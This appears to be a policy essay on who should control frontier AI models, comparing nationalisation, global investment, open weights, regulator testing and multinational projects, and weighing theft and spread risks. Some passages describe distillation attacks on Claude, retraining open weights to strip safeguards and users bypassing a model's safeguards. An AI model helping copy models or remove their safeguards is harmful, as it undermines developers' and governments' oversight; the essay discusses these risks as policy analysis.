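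Control of the strongest public models is not widely dispersed. Three American companies make them, and a few cloud firms supply much of the computing. *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published on Schneier on Security before the nationalisation proposal, argues that funding start-ups to challenge the giants is self-defeating, because the start-ups pay large technology companies for computing and models, and those companies often buy the start-ups. It calls for the government to build its own models, which would add a public holder without removing the private ones.

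Three holders are still better than one in some ways. A second company can repeat a rival's safety test, hire an engineer who left in protest, or serve a customer the rival turned away. These advantages shrink if the companies collude, and they offer little protection against a government that gives all three the same order.

### Shareholders around the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes spreading ownership of the companies developing AGI, however many there are. People, pension funds, charities and governments around the world would buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product or halt development, but it would promise not to seize the companies. In one version, anyone could buy shares with a single vote, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules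 for responsible AI could buy shares with ten or a thousand votes.

Bostrom argues that global investment would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92, so global investment would be slightly less unequal.

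Within the United States, however, government control would be more equal than shareholder ownership if every American had an equal stake. The Gini coefficient would then be 0, whereas the richest 1% own 54% of the shares in public companies. A German saving for a pension and an American with no savings could therefore accept Bostrom's figures and still disagree about which arrangement was fairer. Bostrom would answer the American that equal public control is an optimistic assumption, since a few officials might end up running the project even in a democracy.

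Much of the proposal is designed to stop a government from taking over the AI companies. Companies could keep some of their data centres and weights abroad, where the American government couldn't seize them. Politicians and wealthy investors would own shares, so they would lose money if the government confiscated the companies. A group of foreign countries could hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres, which would stop running unless enough of those countries kept sending approval. These measures would restrain an authoritarian president, but also a Congress that voters had elected to bring AI under public control.

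Many people can own shares in an AGI company without the models themselves being widely held. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. In the single-company version, the government could waive antitrust rules and restrict rivals' access to chips. Millions of people might then own part of the company, but it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes or take its customers. Bostrom also thinks regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly, so the company might have to work unusually closely with the government, which would make it less independent.

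Bostrom calls the governance model "very imperfect" and defends it mainly on the grounds that governments and investors might accept it. The present system already resembles it, and he thinks resisting nationalisation may matter more than perfecting the alternative. He also admits China would probably continue its own projects even if it owned shares in American ones, though perhaps with less urgency.

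### Copies that no government can withdraw

Shareholders still depend on a company to run the model, and a government can give that company orders. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold its Fable 5 model from everyone who wasn't a US citizen. Cowen writes that the only practical way to comply was to take the model down, so American customers lost it too. A hospital running a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines would not have lost access this way.

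That protection has limits. The largest open models need a lot of computing power, which many users rent from cloud companies, and a government can order those companies to cut a customer off. A government can also forbid developers from publishing their next models, as Chinese officials have considered doing. The hospital could keep its old model, but it would fall behind those with access to newer ones.

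Open models spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. There is less evidence about their benefits. Few studies have measured their economic effects, so the report looks to ordinary open-source software, which a 2024 study estimated would add about 2.2% to countries' GDP in the long run. The comparison suggests how large the benefits might be, but it doesn't help estimate the risks, because an advanced AI model might help someone design a weapon in ways that ordinary software can't.

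The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them once they are published. Officials ordered the restriction on Fable 5 because they believed that users had partly bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic denied this, but either way, the company could take the model offline. If it had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn the existing copies, and anyone with enough skill and computing power could have retrained the model to ignore its safeguards. Open weights would prevent a hostile government from cutting off a newspaper's access to a model, but they would also leave a democratic government unable to cut off a terrorist group's.

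Publishing a model whose abilities are already widespread adds little danger, but publishing the first model that can design a new pathogen could add a great deal. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that AI safety institutes and outside experts set safety thresholds, while governments put safeguards in place. Waiting to publish a model gives people time to fix the weaknesses it can exploit, but in the meantime only the developer and its chosen customers have the new capability. Limiting that advantage is one of the main reasons for open weights.

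### Preparing for dangerous capabilities to spread

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put less effort into keeping models out of the wrong hands and more into making misuse less harmful. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence and should become central. Making models behave as intended would be one defence among several. They accept that AI will transform society, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which gives institutions some time to reform.

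The argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that efforts to stop dangerous models from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. One theft or foreign release could defeat them. Resilience instead relies on many separate defences. A hospital, for example, can repair its software, keep backups offline and train its staff to work on paper for a few days. Those measures would help whether the intruder's model was stolen, downloaded or built abroad.

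The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Launch* likewise criticises safety researchers for paying too little attention to defences that assume dangerous capabilities will spread quickly. It reports that research on preventing misuse and misalignment makes up only about 2% of published AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year.

However, some defences take much longer to build than the attacks they are meant to stop. A company may be able to fix a software flaw in days, but protecting a whole population from an engineered virus could take years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks there may not be enough time. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years and soon do things they assumed it couldn't.

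Kapoor and colleagues are testing part of this prediction by asking AI agents to carry out open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the researchers see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended research. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

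Resilience also requires a lot of work from governments. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it, partly because the American federal government struggles with ordinary policymaking and partly because rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society. They warn that policymakers who neglect resilience may have to resort to more drastic, less effective measures. A government that can't get its hospitals to repair their software might still be able to take over three AI companies, but the hospitals would still need the repairs because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and people around the world can already download them.

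## The case for shared control, at home or between states

Other people would divide control of the strongest models instead of giving it all to a government or leaving it all to developers. Within a country, private companies would build the models and a public body would test them, perhaps with the power to block a release. Between countries, several governments would run a project together, or one would lead it and share the results with its allies.

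### Private builders and a public examiner

Shared control at home resembles aviation regulation. Private companies design and build airliners, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a design is safe enough to carry American passengers. A president who misuses the FAA can ground aircraft but doesn't acquire any. An AI testing agency could likewise have some authority over the release of models without owning any.

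The United States has a voluntary version of this, a testing channel that President Trump opened by executive order on 2 June 2026. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, runs classified tests of models' cyber abilities, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray. If a model qualifies, its developer may then give officials access for up to 30 days before release. Trusted partners can use that time to strengthen their defences before attackers get the same model.

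The White House had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it because of worries about American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. That limit applied only to the order, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to require licences for two Anthropic models.

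Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. A later government that wanted compulsory testing would already have the tests and the people to run them, though it would need a new legal basis.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes compulsory testing. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer would have to submit it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI would assess the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards, and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the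 developer could go ahead without penalty.

OpenAI also wants annual audits by outside firms hired by the developers, protection for whistleblowers, and security rules for unreleased weights. Independent assessors would periodically examine powerful models that companies use only internally, which a test before public release would miss. Congress would override state laws that cover the same risks, although OpenAI took many of its proposals from those laws, including California's SB 53.

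In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found that much of this system depends on things that don't yet exist. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how far AI is improving itself, or how likely people are to lose control of it. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. Similarly, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Khan worries most that if Congress overrode SB 53, which is already in force, before CAISI was ready, developers could face neither the state rules nor working federal ones.

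If CAISI found that a new model could break into hospital networks and recommended a two-month delay, OpenAI's proposal would still let the company publish that finding and release the model the next day. Fear of lawsuits might stop it, but Khan points out that OpenAI states the principle of liability without saying how it would work. Anthropic published a different proposal eight days after OpenAI's. By Khan's account, it would create a testing regime like the FAA's, in which the government could block a model that failed or reverse its release.

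Anthropic's version would protect the hospitals better, but it would also let a president punish a company by having its model fail. OpenAI argues for several sources of expertise instead of a "single institutional gatekeeper". Someone who fears a vindictive president more than a reckless company could reasonably prefer the weaker government power in OpenAI's version. Even that version might give the government more than an advisory role. OpenAI wants CAISI to have classified computers that can test frontier models, and running a model there could mean putting a copy of its weights on a government machine.

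Developers might also capture the agency, so that it served the companies it was meant to check. CAISI would develop some of its methods with the developers whose models it tests, since they know those models best. Developers could redact parts of their public reports to protect trade secrets, and OpenAI names nobody to judge whether they redact too much. A start-up would face the full cost of tests and audits just as it reached the frontier, which might benefit the companies already there. Khan suggests that developers file complete reports confidentially with a regulator, and that the agency consult the public before changing binding rules. With only about five frontier developers to examine, the government could also do the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than creating an industry of private assessors.

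### A bill in Congress and a promise at the White House

Two days after OpenAI published its proposal, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

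On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described as drawn from the broader draft. Trahan is a cosponsor. The bill would set one national standard for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the requirements its sponsors listed would let an official stop a release. The bill will expire unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

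On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up internal controls and work with an independent auditor who would assess whether the controls worked. A committee of the company's own board would review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, judged that the United States was sticking to self-regulation for now.

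Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported that Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other", but under the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe, each company polices itself. If an auditor found that a new model could break into hospital networks, the auditor would tell the developer's board, which could release the model anyway. Publicly listed companies also pay their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and punishes false accounts. OpenAI's president signed the accord less than four months after the company wrote, in June, that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments".

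The accord gives the president no custody of models and no power over releases, so a future government would have little to abuse. But because the accord is only a moral promise, companies can leave without legal penalty, and that government would have little to enforce.

### Why allies want more than access

Even a strict and fair American regulator would leave other countries dependent on decisions made in Washington. A hospital in Lyon may run its records through an American model, but its patients can't vote in the American elections that decide who may withdraw the model. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models in June, it at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

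*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper on export controls and national AI capability, argues that dependence on foreign AI models differs from ordinary reliance on a foreign supplier. The supplier's government can withdraw a model in days, much faster than a customer can replace it. It can also restore access selectively and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A country that loses access could also lose its best defensive tools, while attackers can keep using downloaded models or break the rules of commercial ones.

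Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and has since kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI may be even less credible, because the models belong to companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

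Building a national equivalent of a frontier model would be much harder than launching satellites. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country besides the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. They advise other governments to keep copies of open-weight models, with enough domestic computing power to run them, and to use at least two suppliers. They also want the producing states to agree to published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies.

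Such agreements would help as long as the producing government honored them. A share in the project itself might be harder to take away from allies.

### Three plans for a joint project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a plan for a coalition of democracies in which the United States would have most of the votes. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a partnership of governments and companies in which the US government would make the decisions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a project without either the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with considerable talent and computing power but too little to reach the frontier alone.

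| | Forethought | Belfield | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Each founding country holds an encrypted part | The US-based project, and possibly licensed bodies in allied countries | Founders would decide |
| Who votes? | Member countries, in proportion to their shares | Nobody; Washington decides after consulting allies | Founders would decide |
| Who may leave? | No rule | Any ally or company | No rule |
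| What if a member's government changes? | No rule; the new government would inherit its country's votes | No rule; a new US government would inherit control, and a new allied one could withdraw | No rule |

Forethought models its proposed AGI project on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

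The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the rules would receive another 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone and block any proposal. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

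The second condition matters because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and the threshold counted only voting shares, the American share would be 52/77, or about 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The United States could then pass a major decision by itself unless it also needed the other founders' agreement. Forethought requires that agreement in its main proposal but not in the draft treaty in the appendix.

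Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks, and the typical leader in the group is unlikely to want a dictatorship. If Canada elected an aspiring autocrat, the other members could contain the damage. An aspiring autocrat elected in the United States would be more dangerous, because that president would inherit a majority of the votes and half of the computers. To stop Washington taking over the project, the plan would split the weights among the founding members and give them all access to kill switches for the data centres.

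A country that left the treaty would probably lose its right to buy the best chips. If it then trained large models without permission, the members would exclude it from trade in AI. The treaty would be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Members could renegotiate then, but perhaps only after the project had built the system they most wanted to control.

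Belfield compares the project most closely to the F-35 fighter, which American allies helped pay for in return for access and a share of the work. Belfield considers giving the allies votes but expects Washington to reject the idea, since they might cause gridlock or outvote the United States. The allies would have influence mainly because they could leave and take their money and expertise with them, so the project would have to act in ways most of them could accept. American security agencies would guard the computers on American soil.

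What an ally kept after leaving would depend on how the project shared its models. If the ally used them through an API, Washington could cut off its access at once. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends fuel to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it. An ally with its own copy could keep running it after a quarrel, even if the licence forbade this, but would get no newer models. Allies have a historical reason to want more than consultation. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

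A country that relies on American or Chinese models can lose access to them, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues see this as a choice between dependency and weakness, which the bridge powers could escape by pooling their computers, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

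This would probably not be enough to reach the frontier. The plan relies partly on five large European data centres, each with at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. At that minimum, they would have 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski report at a single American site, Colossus 2. The bridge powers would also need American chips, so the US government could slow the project by restricting exports. Abecassis and colleagues answer that better methods can make up for some of the missing scale, as the developers DeepSeek and Mistral have shown, and that even a model somewhat behind the frontier would give the project's members bargaining power.

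The plan leaves the hardest questions about control to the founding governments. Suppose the project's largest data centre is in France, and a newly elected French government wants to leave. The plan doesn't settle whether France would keep the computers, a copy of the weights, or both. It also doesn't settle whether the other members could stop France from publishing any copy it kept.

### Delay, protected companies and the leading state's choice

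Shared control slows decisions. Forethought acknowledges that an international project might be more bureaucratic than an American one, and could fall behind competitors or make dangerous mistakes. The F-35 programme, Belfield's own example, was notorious for delays and rising costs. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed managers who can act quickly under the members' oversight. But some of the delay protects the members. If six governments must agree before a model is deployed, one reckless president can't rush it out, though four cautious governments can also hold back a useful model.

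Both plans that include the United States could also protect the companies already in the lead. Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, and its plan would stop outsiders from training competing models without permission. Belfield's partnership would later absorb the remaining private and national projects if its early stages went well, perhaps because chipmakers would sell their best chips only to the partnership for a time. Outside companies could get those chips only after the partnership had moved on to better ones. A start-up with a safer or cheaper method would then need the project's approval to compete, or would have to use older chips.

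The United States may also see little reason to join. It already has the strongest public models and, by Abecassis and colleagues' estimate, about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. Forethought argues in favour of joining because allies could share the enormous cost, provide researchers and guarantee the supply of chips. If Washington refused, the allies could threaten to withhold chips or the Dutch machines needed to make them, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project. Belfield doubts that the rival would be credible, because the East Asian countries that make many of the chips depend on the United States for their defence against China.

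Forethought replies that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan asks so little of Washington. But asking so little also makes the plan weaker for the allies, because the more power the United States keeps, the less a share in the project protects them from it. Forethought thinks American leaders would be more willing to join if they expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly, though it thinks they probably won't expect this. A president who did expect it would have more reason to share the cost and avoid a conflict, but also more reason to want the result for the United States alone. Withholding chips would do little to stop that president using models American companies had trained, because the data centres running them would already have their chips.

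## Would a single holder reduce theft and spread?

The main security argument for a single project is that dangerous capabilities would spread more slowly if fewer people held them. Capabilities can spread when a thief copies the weights, a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, a developer publishes its weights, or someone elsewhere independently builds an equally capable model. Of these four routes, a national monopoly would affect theft the most and foreign development the least.

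### Foreign developers, publication and copying

Merging the American developers would not stop Chinese ones. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, so the country most likely to build a rival model is China, which is also the country that most worries American supporters of a merger. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai developed capable models in parallel at separate institutions. Grogan also claims that open models have reached frontier performance, but the measured gaps contradict this. The US government can slow foreign developers by restricting exports of advanced chips, but it can do that while American developers remain private.

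A merger would have more effect on publication at home, because one body would decide whether to release any American weights. Congress could achieve much the same by forbidding companies to publish models above some level of danger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary testing channel doesn't cover open models.

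Neither measure would have made much difference to the best downloadable model, which is Chinese. A criminal could still have downloaded it even if no American company had published anything in 2026.

Copying a model from its answers is called distillation. The copier sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to respond similarly. Developers legitimately do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A copier can gain some of the model's abilities without obtaining its weights, and for much less than the cost of developing them independently.

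In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The developers often got the accounts from resellers, who replaced banned accounts and mixed the developers' questions with those of ordinary customers.

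To catch copying, developers can look for thousands of similar questions from coordinated accounts. But Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to block. A state project that sold its best model to the public would have the same problem. It could stop the copying by keeping the model to itself, as private developers already do with their unreleased models, but then hospitals and other customers would also lose access. One clear advantage of a merger is that a copier banned by one American developer could no longer move to another.

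### How well developers guard their weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. RAND (2024) cites an estimate that Google spent nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra, while running a leading model at the time cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its day, and arguably two, with a Meta model leaking in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaks apparently came from people outside the company who had legitimate access to a copy, so the number of people trusted with the weights matters as well as network security.

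RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the levels by the attackers they can resist. SL1 protects against amateurs, SL3 against criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and SL5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target. The RAND study identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

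Frontier developers are at roughly SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), so they probably couldn't keep out a determined state. They have also failed to keep out weaker intruders. In April 2026, a group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model without permission, on the day Anthropic began its limited release. This kind of access doesn't include the model's weights.

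Developers could reach SL5 without merging, but it would take years because they would have to plan new buildings, secure hardware and different ways of working long in advance. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the Institute for Progress, proposes a national effort to get there. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes more than 50 participants who are writing a shared standard, including decision-makers from AI labs, national security leaders and data-centre operators.

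Guarding the weights doesn't protect the methods used to make them. Weights fill terabytes of storage, so a developer can watch for an unusually large transfer, but an engineer can carry a better training method out in memory. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of this knowledge can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND considers such knowledge harder to protect than weights, though not impossible. Merging rival companies' work into a single project could increase the risk. The companies now hide their best methods from one another, but a single project would want its researchers to combine them. One spy on the staff might then learn what had been spread across several companies.

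### One rich target or several poorer ones

Forethought's researchers see good reasons to expect a single project to be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money than any one company and closer access to the government's security experts.

But a single project would be a more valuable target for theft. A foreign state might use its best methods against it, and might attack earlier, before the defences were ready. If the project grew larger than all the companies it replaced combined, it could also be easier to enter in some ways, because it would have more buildings to protect and more insiders who could betray it.

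Forethought's researchers couldn't tell which effect would be larger, but they expect it to depend on who is trying to steal the weights. If security improved, a criminal gang already doing its best could do little more, while China could put more people and money into the attempt. A merger is therefore more likely to reduce the number of groups able to steal the weights than to keep the weights from China. This weakens the security argument for a single project, which relies heavily on keeping China behind, but a merger would still offer some protection against terrorists and smaller states.

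Whether a single project would reduce the risk of theft depends on its own security. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. The chance that all four keep their weights is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of at least one theft. A single project would be safer only if its own yearly risk were below 34%, so it could be three times as likely to suffer a theft as any one developer and still reduce the overall risk.

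The government could instead help the four companies improve their security without merging them:

| Yearly risk for each developer | Chance that at least one of the four loses its weights |
|---|---|
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2% | 8% |

A single project with a 10% risk of theft would be safer than four companies without government help, but slightly less safe than four companies whose risk the government had cut to 2% each. Good security at every company also reduces the benefit of a merger, which has to be weighed against the danger of concentrating power. Even a single project immune to theft would remove only 8 percentage points of risk if it replaced the four companies with government help, compared with 34 if it replaced the four without.

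However, the government has a limited number of experienced investigators and security engineers, so it may not be able to protect four companies as well as it could protect one. If they could reduce the risk of theft to 2% at one site, or to 5% at each of four, the chance of at least one theft would be 2% with a single project and about 19% with four companies.

The risks may also not be independent. Several developers might rent computers from the same cloud company or use the same software, and a single flaw could then expose them all. In the extreme case, a thief would get into all four developers or none, and the chance of any theft would be 10% instead of 34%. A merger would then reduce that chance only if the single project's risk were below 10%.

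The calculation also treats every theft as equally serious. Stealing the fourth-best developer's model would usually do less damage than stealing the best developer's. A single project that pooled everyone's computers and methods would probably have a better model than any one company, so the theft of that model could do more damage than the theft of a company's model.

### What governments have failed to keep secret

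Governments have lost closely guarded secrets. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project kept its scientists behind fences at Los Alamos, New Mexico, censored their letters and told most of its workers nothing about the bomb. Even so, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom British officials had cleared for secret work, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the laboratory, separately gave the Soviets information about its design.

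The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, and the spy Klaus Fuchs didn't confess until the following January. Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved, but many estimate a year or two. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which spies couldn't supply. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computing power to run them, which a large state would probably already have.

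The National Security Agency (NSA) lost hacking tools, which are more like a set of weights. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and would work for anyone with the skill to use it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue, but many organisations didn't install the patch.

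That May, attackers whom the United States and Britain later identified as North Korean used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files for ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. England's health service estimated that it had cancelled about 19,000 appointments as a result. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they obtained the tools. The NSA now tests frontier models for the government.

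These two famous failures show that a state's involvement isn't enough to keep out another state's spies, even when the work is as secret as a bomb project or an intelligence agency's own tools. They can't show how often governments lose secrets, because successful secrecy attracts little attention, and they don't show that companies would have done better. WannaCry also did most of its damage to organisations that could have protected themselves with a patch that had been available for two months.

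### How long containment can last

Even if nobody could steal a project's models, their capabilities would stay exclusive only until someone else developed them. The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Raschka put the gap at 93 days as of 3 December 2026. It had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Earlier leading open models were between 71 and 130 days behind when they came out.

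Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in hacking and other cyber abilities. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

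| Measurement | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it ran fewer tests of that kind, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

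Lambert (2026) warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a gap measured in months can hide large differences between particular abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of another open model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 harder tasks involving recently discovered flaws in browser software, the best closed models gained full control in about 20, and Kimi K3 in none. An open model may therefore match last winter's closed models on average and still lack the ability that worries officials most.

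For cyber capabilities, the recent figures suggest that containment might last about half a year. Suppose a developer builds a model that can break into most hospital networks, and an equally capable open model appears six months later. If four developers held such a model, each with the invented 10% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft during those six months would be about 19%. Merging the developers into a single project could remove at most that much risk, because after six months criminals could download an equivalent model. The project's newer models would still be worth guarding, but each would remain exclusive for a similarly short time.

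The measured gap leaves out unreleased American models. It could also be a poor guide to the effects of a monopoly, because the gap might grow if the monopoly stopped distillation. Anthropic says Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, though the company has a commercial interest in stronger action against those competitors. But Chinese developers may have unreleased models that are better than the ones they publish. If so, the Chinese government could catch up sooner than the public figures suggest, even if criminals and smaller states had to wait for a model they could download.

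AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A merger that extended it from six months to nine would give hospitals three more months to repair their software, but would help only those that made the repairs. These repairs are already urgent. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

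### Evidence that could settle the question

Much of the missing evidence is secret. Developers and intelligence agencies know about some attempts to steal weights, but developers have commercial reasons to say little about them. If developers confidentially reported every serious attempt, including how far the intruder got, the government could replace the invented 10% with an estimate, though the estimate would still miss thefts nobody noticed.

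The government could also test security directly. A team of its best hackers could try to steal a worthless file the size of a frontier model from each developer, and then from a secure government site set up for the purpose. If the team repeatedly broke into the companies even after the government had helped secure them, but failed at the government site, the case for a single project would be much stronger. If it failed everywhere, helping several companies would look good enough. The developers' progress towards SL5 would show whether the government could afford to protect four of them at that level.

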